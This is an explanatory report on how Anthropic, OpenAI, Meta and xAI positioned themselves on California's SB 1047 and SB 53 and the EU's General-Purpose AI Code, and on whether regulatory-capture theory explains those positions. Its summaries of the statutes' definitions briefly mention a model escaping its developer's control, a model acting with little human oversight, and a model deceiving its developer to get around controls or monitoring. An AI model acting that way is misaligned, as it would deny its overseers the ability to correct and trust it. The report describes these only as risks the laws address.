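# Where Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI stood on SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU General-Purpose AI Code, and whether regulatory capture explains it

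## What the three sets of rules require and whom they cover

Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Between 2024 and 2026, California and the European Union both wrote safety rules for these companies. Anthropic, which makes Claude, gave California's SB 1047 conditional support and endorsed its successor, SB 53. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, opposed SB 1047 and then asked for harmonized rules so that it would not have to meet several different sets. Meta, which owns Facebook, refused to sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed one of the code's three chapters.

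A common explanation for this pattern is regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated firms rather than the public. In this view, a company backs safety rules when they would protect its market position, for instance because smaller rivals would find them harder to meet. Whether the explanation fits depends a good deal on what the rules require and whom they cover, and published accounts sometimes get those details wrong.

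The rules also differ in legal status. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, never became law because the governor vetoed it. SB 53, its successor, has bound developers since January 2026. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is optional, but developers must still meet the underlying duties in the EU's AI Act.

### SB 1047 as the legislature passed it

State senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco wrote SB 1047, and both houses passed the final version at the end of August 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis of the June text, describes a new Frontier Model Division inside state government and a duty to give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe. By August, a round of amendments that included some of Anthropic's requests had removed the Division and softened the duty to "reasonable care". A company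 letter from early summer is therefore about a somewhat different bill from the one that reached the governor.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to "covered models", meaning models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, if that computing power also cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A company that further trained an existing covered model became a developer itself only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have reset the operation counts by regulation. It could not have changed the dollar amounts, which were adjusted only for inflation, so cheaper computing alone would never have brought a startup with a small training budget under the bill. In June 2024 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the models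 at issue as "not yet known to exist".

The bill targeted "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties, or at least $500 million of damage, from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable gravity also counted. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

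The duties began before training, when a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build the capability to shut it down promptly, and write a "safety and security protocol". This was the bill's name for a safety framework, a company's written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. The protocol had to describe the tests for critical harm and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail that an outsider could check whether the company had followed the protocol. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and show the full one to the state's Attorney General on request.

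Before release, the developer also had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. The bill's strictest rule barred the developer from releasing the model, or using it for much beyond training and testing, if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The shutdown duty covered training runs, and models and copies under the developer's control, but not copies on other people's computers. People who work with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, had feared a broader duty. The bill's duty of reasonable care did extend to "derivatives", which included unmodified copies and many copies that other people had altered, whoever controlled them. A company that released its parameters would therefore have had to consider in advance what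 others might do with them.

From 2026, each developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the audit report. The bill required a chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. It gave developers 72 hours to report a safety incident to the Attorney General, including events that hurt nobody, such as the theft of a model's parameters, if they demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. It required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model, and it barred retaliation against employees and contractors who reported dangers.

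The Attorney General would have enforced the bill in civil court. The bill allowed fines for breaking the safety rules only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. It capped fines at 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that only just met the $100 million test. Courts could also award damages, including punitive damages.

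The clause on injunctions, by contrast, did not require harm, so on its wording the Attorney General could have sued over a missing or inadequate protocol before anything went wrong. The final bill kept only this part of pre-harm enforcement, the state's power to sue or penalise a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm has happened.

The bill listed four considerations, none of them conclusive, for a court to weigh in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, how rigorously the developer investigated and managed the risks, and how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. The last consideration matters for the capture question because it would have let the most careful company's practice count as evidence against a less careful rival.

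### The veto and the working group

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to the threshold. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be equally dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a model's use involved high-risk settings, critical decisions or sensitive data, yet applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

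He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before regulating AI, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

These reasons are hard to reconcile with his signing SB 53 a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations, adds a revenue threshold that limits the heavier duties to fewer companies, and is no more tailored to the setting in which people use a model. But it requires much less of developers than SB 1047 would have. The weight of SB 1047's duties probably influenced the veto more than the veto message suggests, though the message alone is not enough to establish this.

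On the day of the veto, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) named three people to help the state find a replacement for the vetoed bill: Fei-Fei Li, co-director of Stanford's institute for human-centered AI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley. They led what became the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which circulated a draft report in March 2025 and published the final version on 17 June.

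In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any bill. They offered eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify", which in practice meant making companies publish more about their safety practices and testing, protecting whistleblowers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and setting up a government system for incident reports. They advised starting with a narrow definition of an incident and widening it as reports came in, with mandatory reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. They also thought the evidence of danger had grown since the veto of SB 1047. One example was Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because the company could not rule out that the model needed them.

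Bommasani and colleagues gave more practical advice on thresholds than Newsom did in his criticism. A law can base its threshold on the developer's size, the cost of training, the model's measured capabilities, or how widely the model is used. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it can test the model only once it exists and measure its use even later. Bommasani and colleagues recommended choosing the measure that fits the rule's purpose, such as revenue or headcount if the aim is to protect startups. They also wanted the numbers to be easy to update.

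Wiener had introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) describes the September version as an attempt to carry out the report's recommendations. That seems fair on transparency, whistleblowers and incident reports. But the report treats third-party assessment as a key instrument, while the statute only makes large developers describe how they use outside assessors and summarise how far those assessors took part. In the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), Cuéllar, Li and Chayes cautiously described the law as a move towards the principles in their report.

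### SB 53 as enacted

The Senate gave SB 53 its final approval on 13 September 2025 by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It took effect on 1 January 2026, the date given in the law firm DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The law is formally named the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and nearly all of its duties are to publish or report something.

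*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), AGORA's plain-text copy of the statute, sets out two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). The definition has no cost threshold. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

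Large frontier developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", the statute's name for a safety framework. It must cover ten topics, including how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it secures unreleased models against theft, and how it manages risks from using them internally. The company must review the framework every year and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change.

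A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard for frameworks. A company can publish a weak framework and still comply, as long as it addresses all ten topics. But a company that fails to follow its own framework violates the law.

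Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report needs only basic information, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models used inside the company, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, can serve as the transparency report if it contains the required information.

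A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. SB 53 defines an incident much more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

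SB 53's whistleblower protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Unlike SB 1047, it leaves out contractors. A frontier developer may not punish covered employees for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports and give whoever made the report monthly updates.

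Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Some accounts give a higher maximum, such as the $10 million for repeated violations in the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*. Earlier versions of the bill had a $10 million ceiling and required independent audits from 2030, but the legislature removed both before the final vote, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded in its September analysis.

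SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must still publish its short report and disclose incidents, but it faces no civil penalty under the Act if it doesn't. This gap matters for any claim that SB 53 burdens small rivals.

Under SB 53, the Attorney General can seek penalties for a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident or a breach of the company's own framework, even if no one has been hurt. SB 53 leaves out SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, and with it the power to sue a company because its precautions were inadequate. It also leaves out SB 1047's shutdown requirement and its ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

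The Act also lets the Office of Emergency Services designate a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict as California's, and a developer that meets it is deemed to meet California's. This deemed compliance covers only incident reports. The Act overrides local rules from 2025 or later on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and it does not apply where federal law preempts it. In his signing message, quoted in Axios' *Newsom signs major California AI bill* (2025), Newsom wrote that national standards at least as protective as SB 53 would call for further action to spare businesses duplicate or conflicting requirements.

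### The Code and the AI Act behind it

The binding text in Europe is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. Article 53 applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market. It requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training data. Providers of free and open-source models that don't pose systemic risk are exempt from the documentation duties, but not the copyright ones.

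Article 55 adds safety duties for providers of models with systemic risk, who must test the models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the California threshold. A provider can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can designate a model below that threshold. Neither set of duties has a revenue test, so a small company with a large enough model is covered.

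The Code, published on 10 July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Its transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53 and cover all general-purpose models. Its safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55 and covers models with systemic risk. That chapter calls for a safety framework and a report on each such model to the Commission's AI Office. These documents resemble SB 53's framework and transparency report, except that they go to a regulator.

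Signing the Code gives a provider a simpler way to show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55. According to the European Commission, providers may rely on the Code for this once the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have assessed it as adequate. The Commission then focuses on whether the signatory follows the Code. It also said it would treat a company that had not implemented every commitment immediately after signing as acting in good faith. Signatories can withdraw at any time.

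A provider may also leave out a chapter of the Code, as xAI did with two. It then cannot rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance on that subject, but its legal duties do not change. The same applies to a company that signs nothing, such as Meta, which must show by other adequate means that it complies, report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient. The European Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code, so a provider that rejects the Code may still have to measure itself against it. Non-signatories may also face more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they do.

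Refusing to sign therefore does not exempt a company from any of the Act's requirements. The company loses some convenience and probably some goodwill, but it has more room to argue that a different method satisfies the law. How much this helps depends on how the Commission uses its powers.

The duties for new models began on 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers started on 2 August 2026. Under the Act as adopted, it can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the ceiling is €300 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

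| | SB 1047 (final text, August 2024) | SB 53 (in force from January 2026) | The Code and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Never became law; Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Binding California statute | Code optional; Articles 53 and 55 of the Act binding |
| Coverage | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in training compute, plus large fine-tunes of them | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | All general-purpose models on the EU market; extra duties for systemic-risk models, with a presumption above 10^25 operations |
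| Main duties | Safety protocol, reasonable care, shutdown capability, yearly independent audit, no release at unreasonable risk | Published framework and risk summaries for large developers; short transparency report for all; whistleblower protection | Documentation and copyright duties for all, with partial open-source exemptions; testing, risk reduction and cybersecurity for systemic-risk models |
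| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent danger | Serious incidents, for systemic-risk models |
| Enforcement | Attorney General; fines of up to 10 percent of compute cost, then 30 percent, after harm or imminent threat; injunctions without that condition | Attorney General; up to $1 million per violation, large developers only | European Commission, from 2 August 2026; up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

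## What a capture account predicts about who supports safety rules

"Regulatory capture" can mean two nearly opposite things when applied to AI safety rules. In protective capture, established firms obtain rules that burden their rivals or keep entrants out. In weakening capture, firms obtain laxer rules or weaker enforcement for themselves. A critic who uses both meanings can explain any company's position after the fact, since support fits protective capture and opposition fits weakening capture. A fair test therefore requires predicting in advance who will support a rule, who will oppose it and what each side will ask for.

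### Regulation that an industry wants

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that regulation is usually "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Capture theory is usually traced to this article, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in it.

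Stigler began with the state's power to coerce, which an industry can use to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products or fix prices. He thought firms would usually prefer control of entry to cash, because a subsidy would attract newcomers who would share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

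He also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were starting to take freight from the railroads. States allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where railroads mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. But states with better roads also allowed heavier trucks, so the public's interest in protecting its highways seems to have mattered too.

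Stigler expected small firms to have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input, and the largest received 3.8 percent. An exemption for small AI developers would therefore not have surprised him. He accepted that some regulation hurts the regulated industry, but called such cases exceptional. That claim is probably the weakest part of his article, and an anniversary essay in ProMarket puts overclaiming first among the article's faults.

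Sam Peltzman's 1976 article *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* made the theory less one-sided. In its model, a politician seeks support from several groups at once, so producers and consumers each get some of what they want. A law can therefore contain terms that its main beneficiary dislikes.

Peltzman later observed that regulation can benefit the public on balance and still favour large firms, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). Drug companies must prove that new drugs are safe and effective, and an established company can bear that cost more easily than a small innovator. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 aimed to make American banks safer, but its costs drove many smaller banks out of business. If SB 53 favoured the largest AI developers, that alone would not make it a bad safety law.

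Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a rule can attract both principled and self-interested supporters. While reviewing proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, Yandle was surprised that industry representatives sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. The title refers to laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors were closed.

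The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists in Yandle's account of bootleggers and Baptists. The comparison is harder to apply within a company, because Yandle's two groups were different people, while one AI company can both fear a catastrophe and expect to profit from a rule meant to prevent it.

### When a costly rule pays

Unlike bootleggers, who do not have to obey the closing law, an AI company that supports a safety rule usually has to obey it. The company therefore gains only if the rule hurts its rivals enough to make up for its own costs. Economists call this strategy "raising rivals' costs."

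*Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) analyses a market with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the small firms' costs rise, they produce less, and the dominant firm can raise its price or sell more. The dominant firm profits if the price it can charge for its original output rises by more than its own average cost. Unlike selling at a loss to drive rivals out, this strategy can be profitable immediately, and it can work even if the rivals stay in business. Salop and Scheffman list product standards and other government regulations among the possible means, and note that a mandatory standard may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

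A simpler textbook model with two firms shows how unequal the burden has to be. Both firms sell the same product, and each chooses its output in response to the other's. The price is P = a − Q, where Q = q₁ + q₂ is total output and a is the price at which nobody would buy. Making each unit costs c₁ for firm 1 and c₂ for firm 2.

Firm 1's profit is (a − q₁ − q₂ − c₁)q₁, which is highest when q₁ = (a − c₁ − q₂)/2. Likewise, firm 2 does best when q₂ = (a − c₂ − q₁)/2. Solving the two equations together gives:

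q₁ = (a − 2c₁ + c₂)/3

Firm 1's margin on each unit, P − c₁, comes to the same amount, so its profit is:

(a − 2c₁ + c₂)²/9

Firm 1's own cost has twice the weight of its rival's in this formula. So as long as both firms stay in the market, a rule raises firm 1's profit only if it raises the rival's unit cost by more than twice as much as firm 1's. The table shows the results for a = 100 and starting costs of 40 for each firm.

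| Rise in firm 1's unit cost | Rise in firm 2's unit cost | Firm 1's profit | Firm 2's profit | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 400 | 400 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 6 | about 427 | about 278 | 62.7 |
| 2 | 3 | about 387 | about 348 | 61.7 |
| 4 | 4 | about 348 | about 348 | 62.7 |

If the rule raises firm 1's costs by 2 and its rival's by 3, firm 1 still loses, even though the rival's increase is 50% larger. Customers pay the same price when the costs rise by 2 and 6 as when both rise by 4, because the price depends only on the sum of the two costs. You therefore cannot tell from prices alone whether the rule helped one firm against the other.

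The factor of two is specific to a market with two firms. With five such firms, the rivals' average cost increase needs to be only 25 percent larger than firm 1's. These figures don't apply directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, because the example assumes identical products and AI models differ from one another. But the example does show that a company won't necessarily gain from a rule that is expensive for its rivals, because its own added cost matters at least as much. That added cost is almost zero for a company that already does what the rule requires.

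Salop and Scheffman also describe an exception in which an equal rise in every firm's costs can increase profits across an industry that barriers already protect from entry. This requires that customers keep buying at higher prices and that the cost of producing an extra unit rises by more than the average cost. So a rule that all the leading firms support could still protect them.

Many safety duties add little to the cost of each sale, because a company has to write a safety framework and test a model whether it has a thousand users or a hundred million. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that the older theory focused on costs that vary with output. In the two-firm model, a fixed cost reduces both firms' profits but doesn't change their output if both stay in the market, so a firm can gain from the cost only if it keeps a rival out.

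Suppose firm 1 is already in the market, firm 2 is deciding whether to enter, and both have unit costs of 40. Firm 1 would earn 900 alone. If firm 2 enters, each firm earns 400 before firm 2's setup cost of 350. Firm 2 therefore expects to gain 50 by entering, so it enters.

If a rule makes each firm spend 60 on compliance, firm 2 would lose 10 by entering, so it stays out. Firm 1 then earns 840, more than twice the 400 it would earn without the rule, even though both firms face the same requirement. If the rule exempts small firms, firm 2 enters and firm 1 earns 340, less than it would with no rule. A company that wants safety rules to keep startups out should therefore oppose such an exemption.

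An exemption for companies below a certain revenue could still discourage a small company from growing past that point. Large rivals would not be exempt, so the rule could burden them even though it does nothing to stop new companies from entering the market.

### Rules that firms weaken

*Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) uses the term "corrosive capture" for what this report calls weakening capture. It can happen when legislators write a rule or when an agency applies and enforces it. One of the book's examples is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking agencies ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the institutions they supervised. A company that asks for a single federal AI standard may want to avoid duplicate paperwork or may want a weaker rule.

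Weakening capture can involve supporting a law. In 1892 the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission. He wrote that the Commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision, while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal". By the same logic, an AI company might endorse a light law to avoid a stricter one. Carpenter and Moss caution that Olney's letter records what one interested observer expected, not direct evidence that the railroads captured the Commission.

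In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the book's closing chapter, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is now probably much more common than pressure to expand it. The book's introduction suggests one reason is that an industry can more easily unite behind less regulation, since all firms can benefit from lower compliance costs, whereas entry barriers help some firms at the expense of others. If that is right, trade associations are more likely to lobby for weaker AI rules than for protective ones, whatever individual members say.

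Carpenter and Moss set a high standard of proof for capture. Anyone who claims it should offer an account of the public interest that others could show to be wrong, then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's. They should also show that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that a firm had a motive or benefited is not enough. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who observed that all regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners is almost certain to find some.

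A case from 1927 shows how such a search can mislead. The Federal Radio Commission refused to expand the range of frequencies available for broadcasting, and later writers blamed the quiet influence of existing broadcasters who wanted to limit competition. Moss and his co-author Jonathan Decker checked the record and found essentially no evidence of that influence. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

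The standard is stricter than is needed to explain a company's position. If a company supports a bill in the hope of hurting its rivals but fails to get the bill it wants, that hope explains its support even though the law is not captured. Claiming that a company had this motive still requires evidence of intent, such as lobbying or requests for particular amendments.

Carpenter and Moss also think deregulation through elected bodies is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency that strays from its legal duties. California's elected legislators and governor decided what happened to SB 1047 and SB 53.

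### Capture theory in studies of AI policy

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts about which US policy outcomes would amount to regulatory capture and how industry might bring them about. The experts were mainly concerned about an absence of AI regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that overemphasizes some policy goals at the expense of others. The first two would be weakening capture, whereas critics have accused Anthropic of protective capture.

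Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems policymakers take up, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, and direct advocacy came up in 13. Ten experts mentioned influence over academic research, nine mentioned information management, seven mentioned the industry's social status, and seven mentioned its influence over the media. To counter these, Wei and colleagues recommended measures including more technical expertise in government and independent funding for AI work outside the companies.

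These numbers measure how often experts named a channel, but a channel that everyone names may still have little effect on a given bill. The study came out in October 2024, a few weeks after the veto of SB 1047, so it could not have covered SB 53 or the EU's Code. It is good evidence of what specialists feared, but not of why any particular company took its position.

In a larger study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues listed 27 patterns of corporate capture and searched for them in 100 news articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025. The events were the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. The researchers found 249 instances, according to their group, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin.

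A tally like this can show that industry influence takes many forms, but not how often companies tried and failed. It also doesn't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard, which requires a shift in policy and evidence that the industry caused it. None of the four events concerned the California bills, though the AI Act negotiations did shape the duties behind the Code.

*Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 article, gives three reasons why AI might be especially vulnerable to capture: rapid innovation, the concentration of resources in a few companies, and the gap between what those companies know and what regulators know. Policymakers who recognise that they lack expertise turn to the dominant companies, which have their own interests. But relying on industry for information does not prove capture. Moss and Carpenter cite the political scientist Nolan McCarty, who showed that regulators of a complex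 industry may appear to favour it even when they are pursuing the public interest.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) opposes a central AI regulator, partly because companies might capture it, but notes that large technology firms have often turned existing rules to their advantage instead of seeking new barriers to competition. In *AI Policy for Whom?*, Ericson, Carli and colleagues (2025) describe AI governance as captured by capitalist interests and propose an openly anti-capitalist alternative. Their criticism applies about equally to Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, so it can't explain why the four companies disagreed.

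### What each explanation predicts

The two-firm model suggests a version of protective capture in which market leaders support rules because they can comply more cheaply than their rivals, for instance by spreading fixed costs over more revenue. This is narrower than the common claim that market leaders support regulation. A leader with unusually high compliance costs should oppose the rule, and a smaller company that already complies may support it.

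Market position and compliance cost therefore need to be measured separately, and critics shouldn't switch from one to the other to save the theory. The table shows what protective capture, weakening capture and six other explanations imply.

| Explanation | What a company should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Protective capture | Support rules if it leads the market, oppose them if it is behind or just entering; as a supporter, seek wide coverage | Leaders oppose the rules, or supporters ask for exemptions that help their rivals |
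| Weakening capture | Oppose or dilute rules that cover it, or back a light rule to prevent a stricter one | It asks for stricter duties or penalties for itself |
| Plain cost avoidance | Oppose rules in proportion to its own costs, whatever they do to rivals | It supports a rule that costs it a great deal |
| Sincere belief about risk | Take positions that match its stated view of the danger, in private as well as in public | Its position follows its commercial interest while its view of the danger stays the same |
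| Wish to bind less careful competitors | Support rules close to its existing safety practice, especially for rivals with similarly capable models | It spent little on safety before the rules were in prospect |
| Reputation | Support rules when the public will notice and the cost is low | It works hard in private for a costly rule |
| Open-weight business model | Object to duties over copies of its models that it cannot control | It objects just as strongly to rules without such duties |
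| Copyright exposure | Resist copyright and training-data duties but accept safety duties | It opposes safety rules that contain no copyright terms |

The wish to bind less careful competitors is the hardest motive to distinguish from protective capture. Suppose firm 1 in the model already spends 4 per unit on safety, firm 2 spends nothing, and firm 1 earns about 300. If a rule makes firm 2 spend 4 as well, firm 1's profit rises to about 348, while its own cost per unit doesn't change. The same formula describes raising rivals' costs. But if the safety spending is worthwhile, the rule also stops firm 2 from profiting by neglecting safety.

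The models a company wants a rule to cover give some indication of whether it is worried about careless rivals or seeking protection from competition. A company worried about careless rivals has reason to want the rule to cover every comparably dangerous model, including open-weight ones, but little reason to burden a startup whose models are far less capable. A company seeking protection would want the startup covered too. It should also resist new duties that would be burdensome for itself, whereas a company that wants higher standards might accept some of them.

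An exemption for small firms in the final law is weak evidence of why large firms supported the bill, because legislators may have added it to please small firms, as Stigler would expect. Who asked for the exemption matters more. If a large company that supported the bill proposed or defended the exemption, keeping out new competitors becomes a poor explanation for its support, though the company might still hope to burden its large rivals.

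A well-funded developer's public endorsement of a transparency law is very weak evidence of its motives. The company might want protection, believe the risk is serious, hope to bind its competitors or value its reputation. The endorsement could even reflect capture that weakens regulation, if the company preferred the law to something stricter. Opposition is similarly ambiguous. A company may oppose a bill to save money or because it thinks the bill would do more harm than good.

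Cost avoidance and weakening capture can lead companies to send identical letters asking for deletions. To show that a request is weakening capture, a critic has to argue separately that the deleted provision served the public. Requests for harmonization are ambiguous in the same way. A company that only wants to avoid duplicate compliance should accept a federal standard as strict as the state's, so a proposal to replace state law with something much weaker, or with nothing, would point towards weakening capture.

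Explaining Meta's refusal to sign the Code and xAI's partial signature requires a different comparison, between rules that differ in content. California's two bills had no copyright chapter, so copyright exposure can't explain a company's opposition to them. If a company opposes a bill because of its open-weight duties, its opposition should soften when the bill drops those duties or when the company stops releasing its models' weights.

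The most useful evidence for or against protective capture would come from changes over time, because these companies' market positions have moved quickly. If protective capture explains their support, a company should become more willing to support costly rules as it gains ground on its rivals, and less willing as it falls behind. If a company supported similar rules both as a distant challenger and as a leader, its market position would explain little of its support.

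## Anthropic: from conditional support to endorsement

Anthropic refused to support SB 1047 in July 2024, cautiously approved of the amended bill four weeks later, and endorsed the much lighter SB 53 in September 2025. It has been criticized from opposite sides. In 2024, some AI safety advocates worried that the company was weakening SB 1047. In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, accused it of using fear to obtain rules that hurt startups.

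### The letter of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 Anthropic's state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) promised to support SB 1047 if the legislature made every change requested in the letter, and said it "may or may not" support the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

Anthropic agreed that a law was needed because it expected AI models to become capable of catastrophic harm soon and did not think private companies had enough incentive to manage the risk. Since 2023 it had followed a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which calls for stricter safeguards as models become more capable. After two product launches under this policy, Anthropic judged such a framework a reasonable burden for any company able to spend $100 million on training a model.

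Anthropic objected mainly to pre-harm enforcement, which the July version of the bill backed with large penalties. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its leaders had spent months drafting the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the first launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. A new state agency with no experience building frontier models could easily require the wrong precautions.

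Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. Each company would write and publish its own safety protocol. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a company failed to write or implement a protocol, made false statements about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. After a catastrophe, a court would consider the protocol's quality when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. The developer could share liability even if someone else had misused the model. Anthropic argued that an AI developer can train a model to refuse, while the manufacturer of a terrorist's laptop has no realistic way to prevent the attack.

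The problem with this proposal is that a company can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion caused $200 billion of damage, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost, so the threat of liability would give them too little reason to prevent the damage. The letter contains no solution to this problem.

Several of the requests would have helped smaller companies, whereas a company trying to burden small rivals would have wanted the bill to apply more widely. Anthropic wanted to let a state agency raise the thresholds so that the bill covered fewer models. It also wanted a company that adapted someone else's model to count as a developer only if it spent more than $10 million or 10 percent of the original training cost, whichever was greater. For a model that cost $300 million to train, that would have been $30 million.

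Other requests would have benefited Anthropic itself. It wanted more time to report incidents, narrower whistleblower protection and no references to perjury. It also asked that courts not be able to order a developer to delete a model completely, and proposed that the developer keep a few highly secured copies.

### The letter of August 2024

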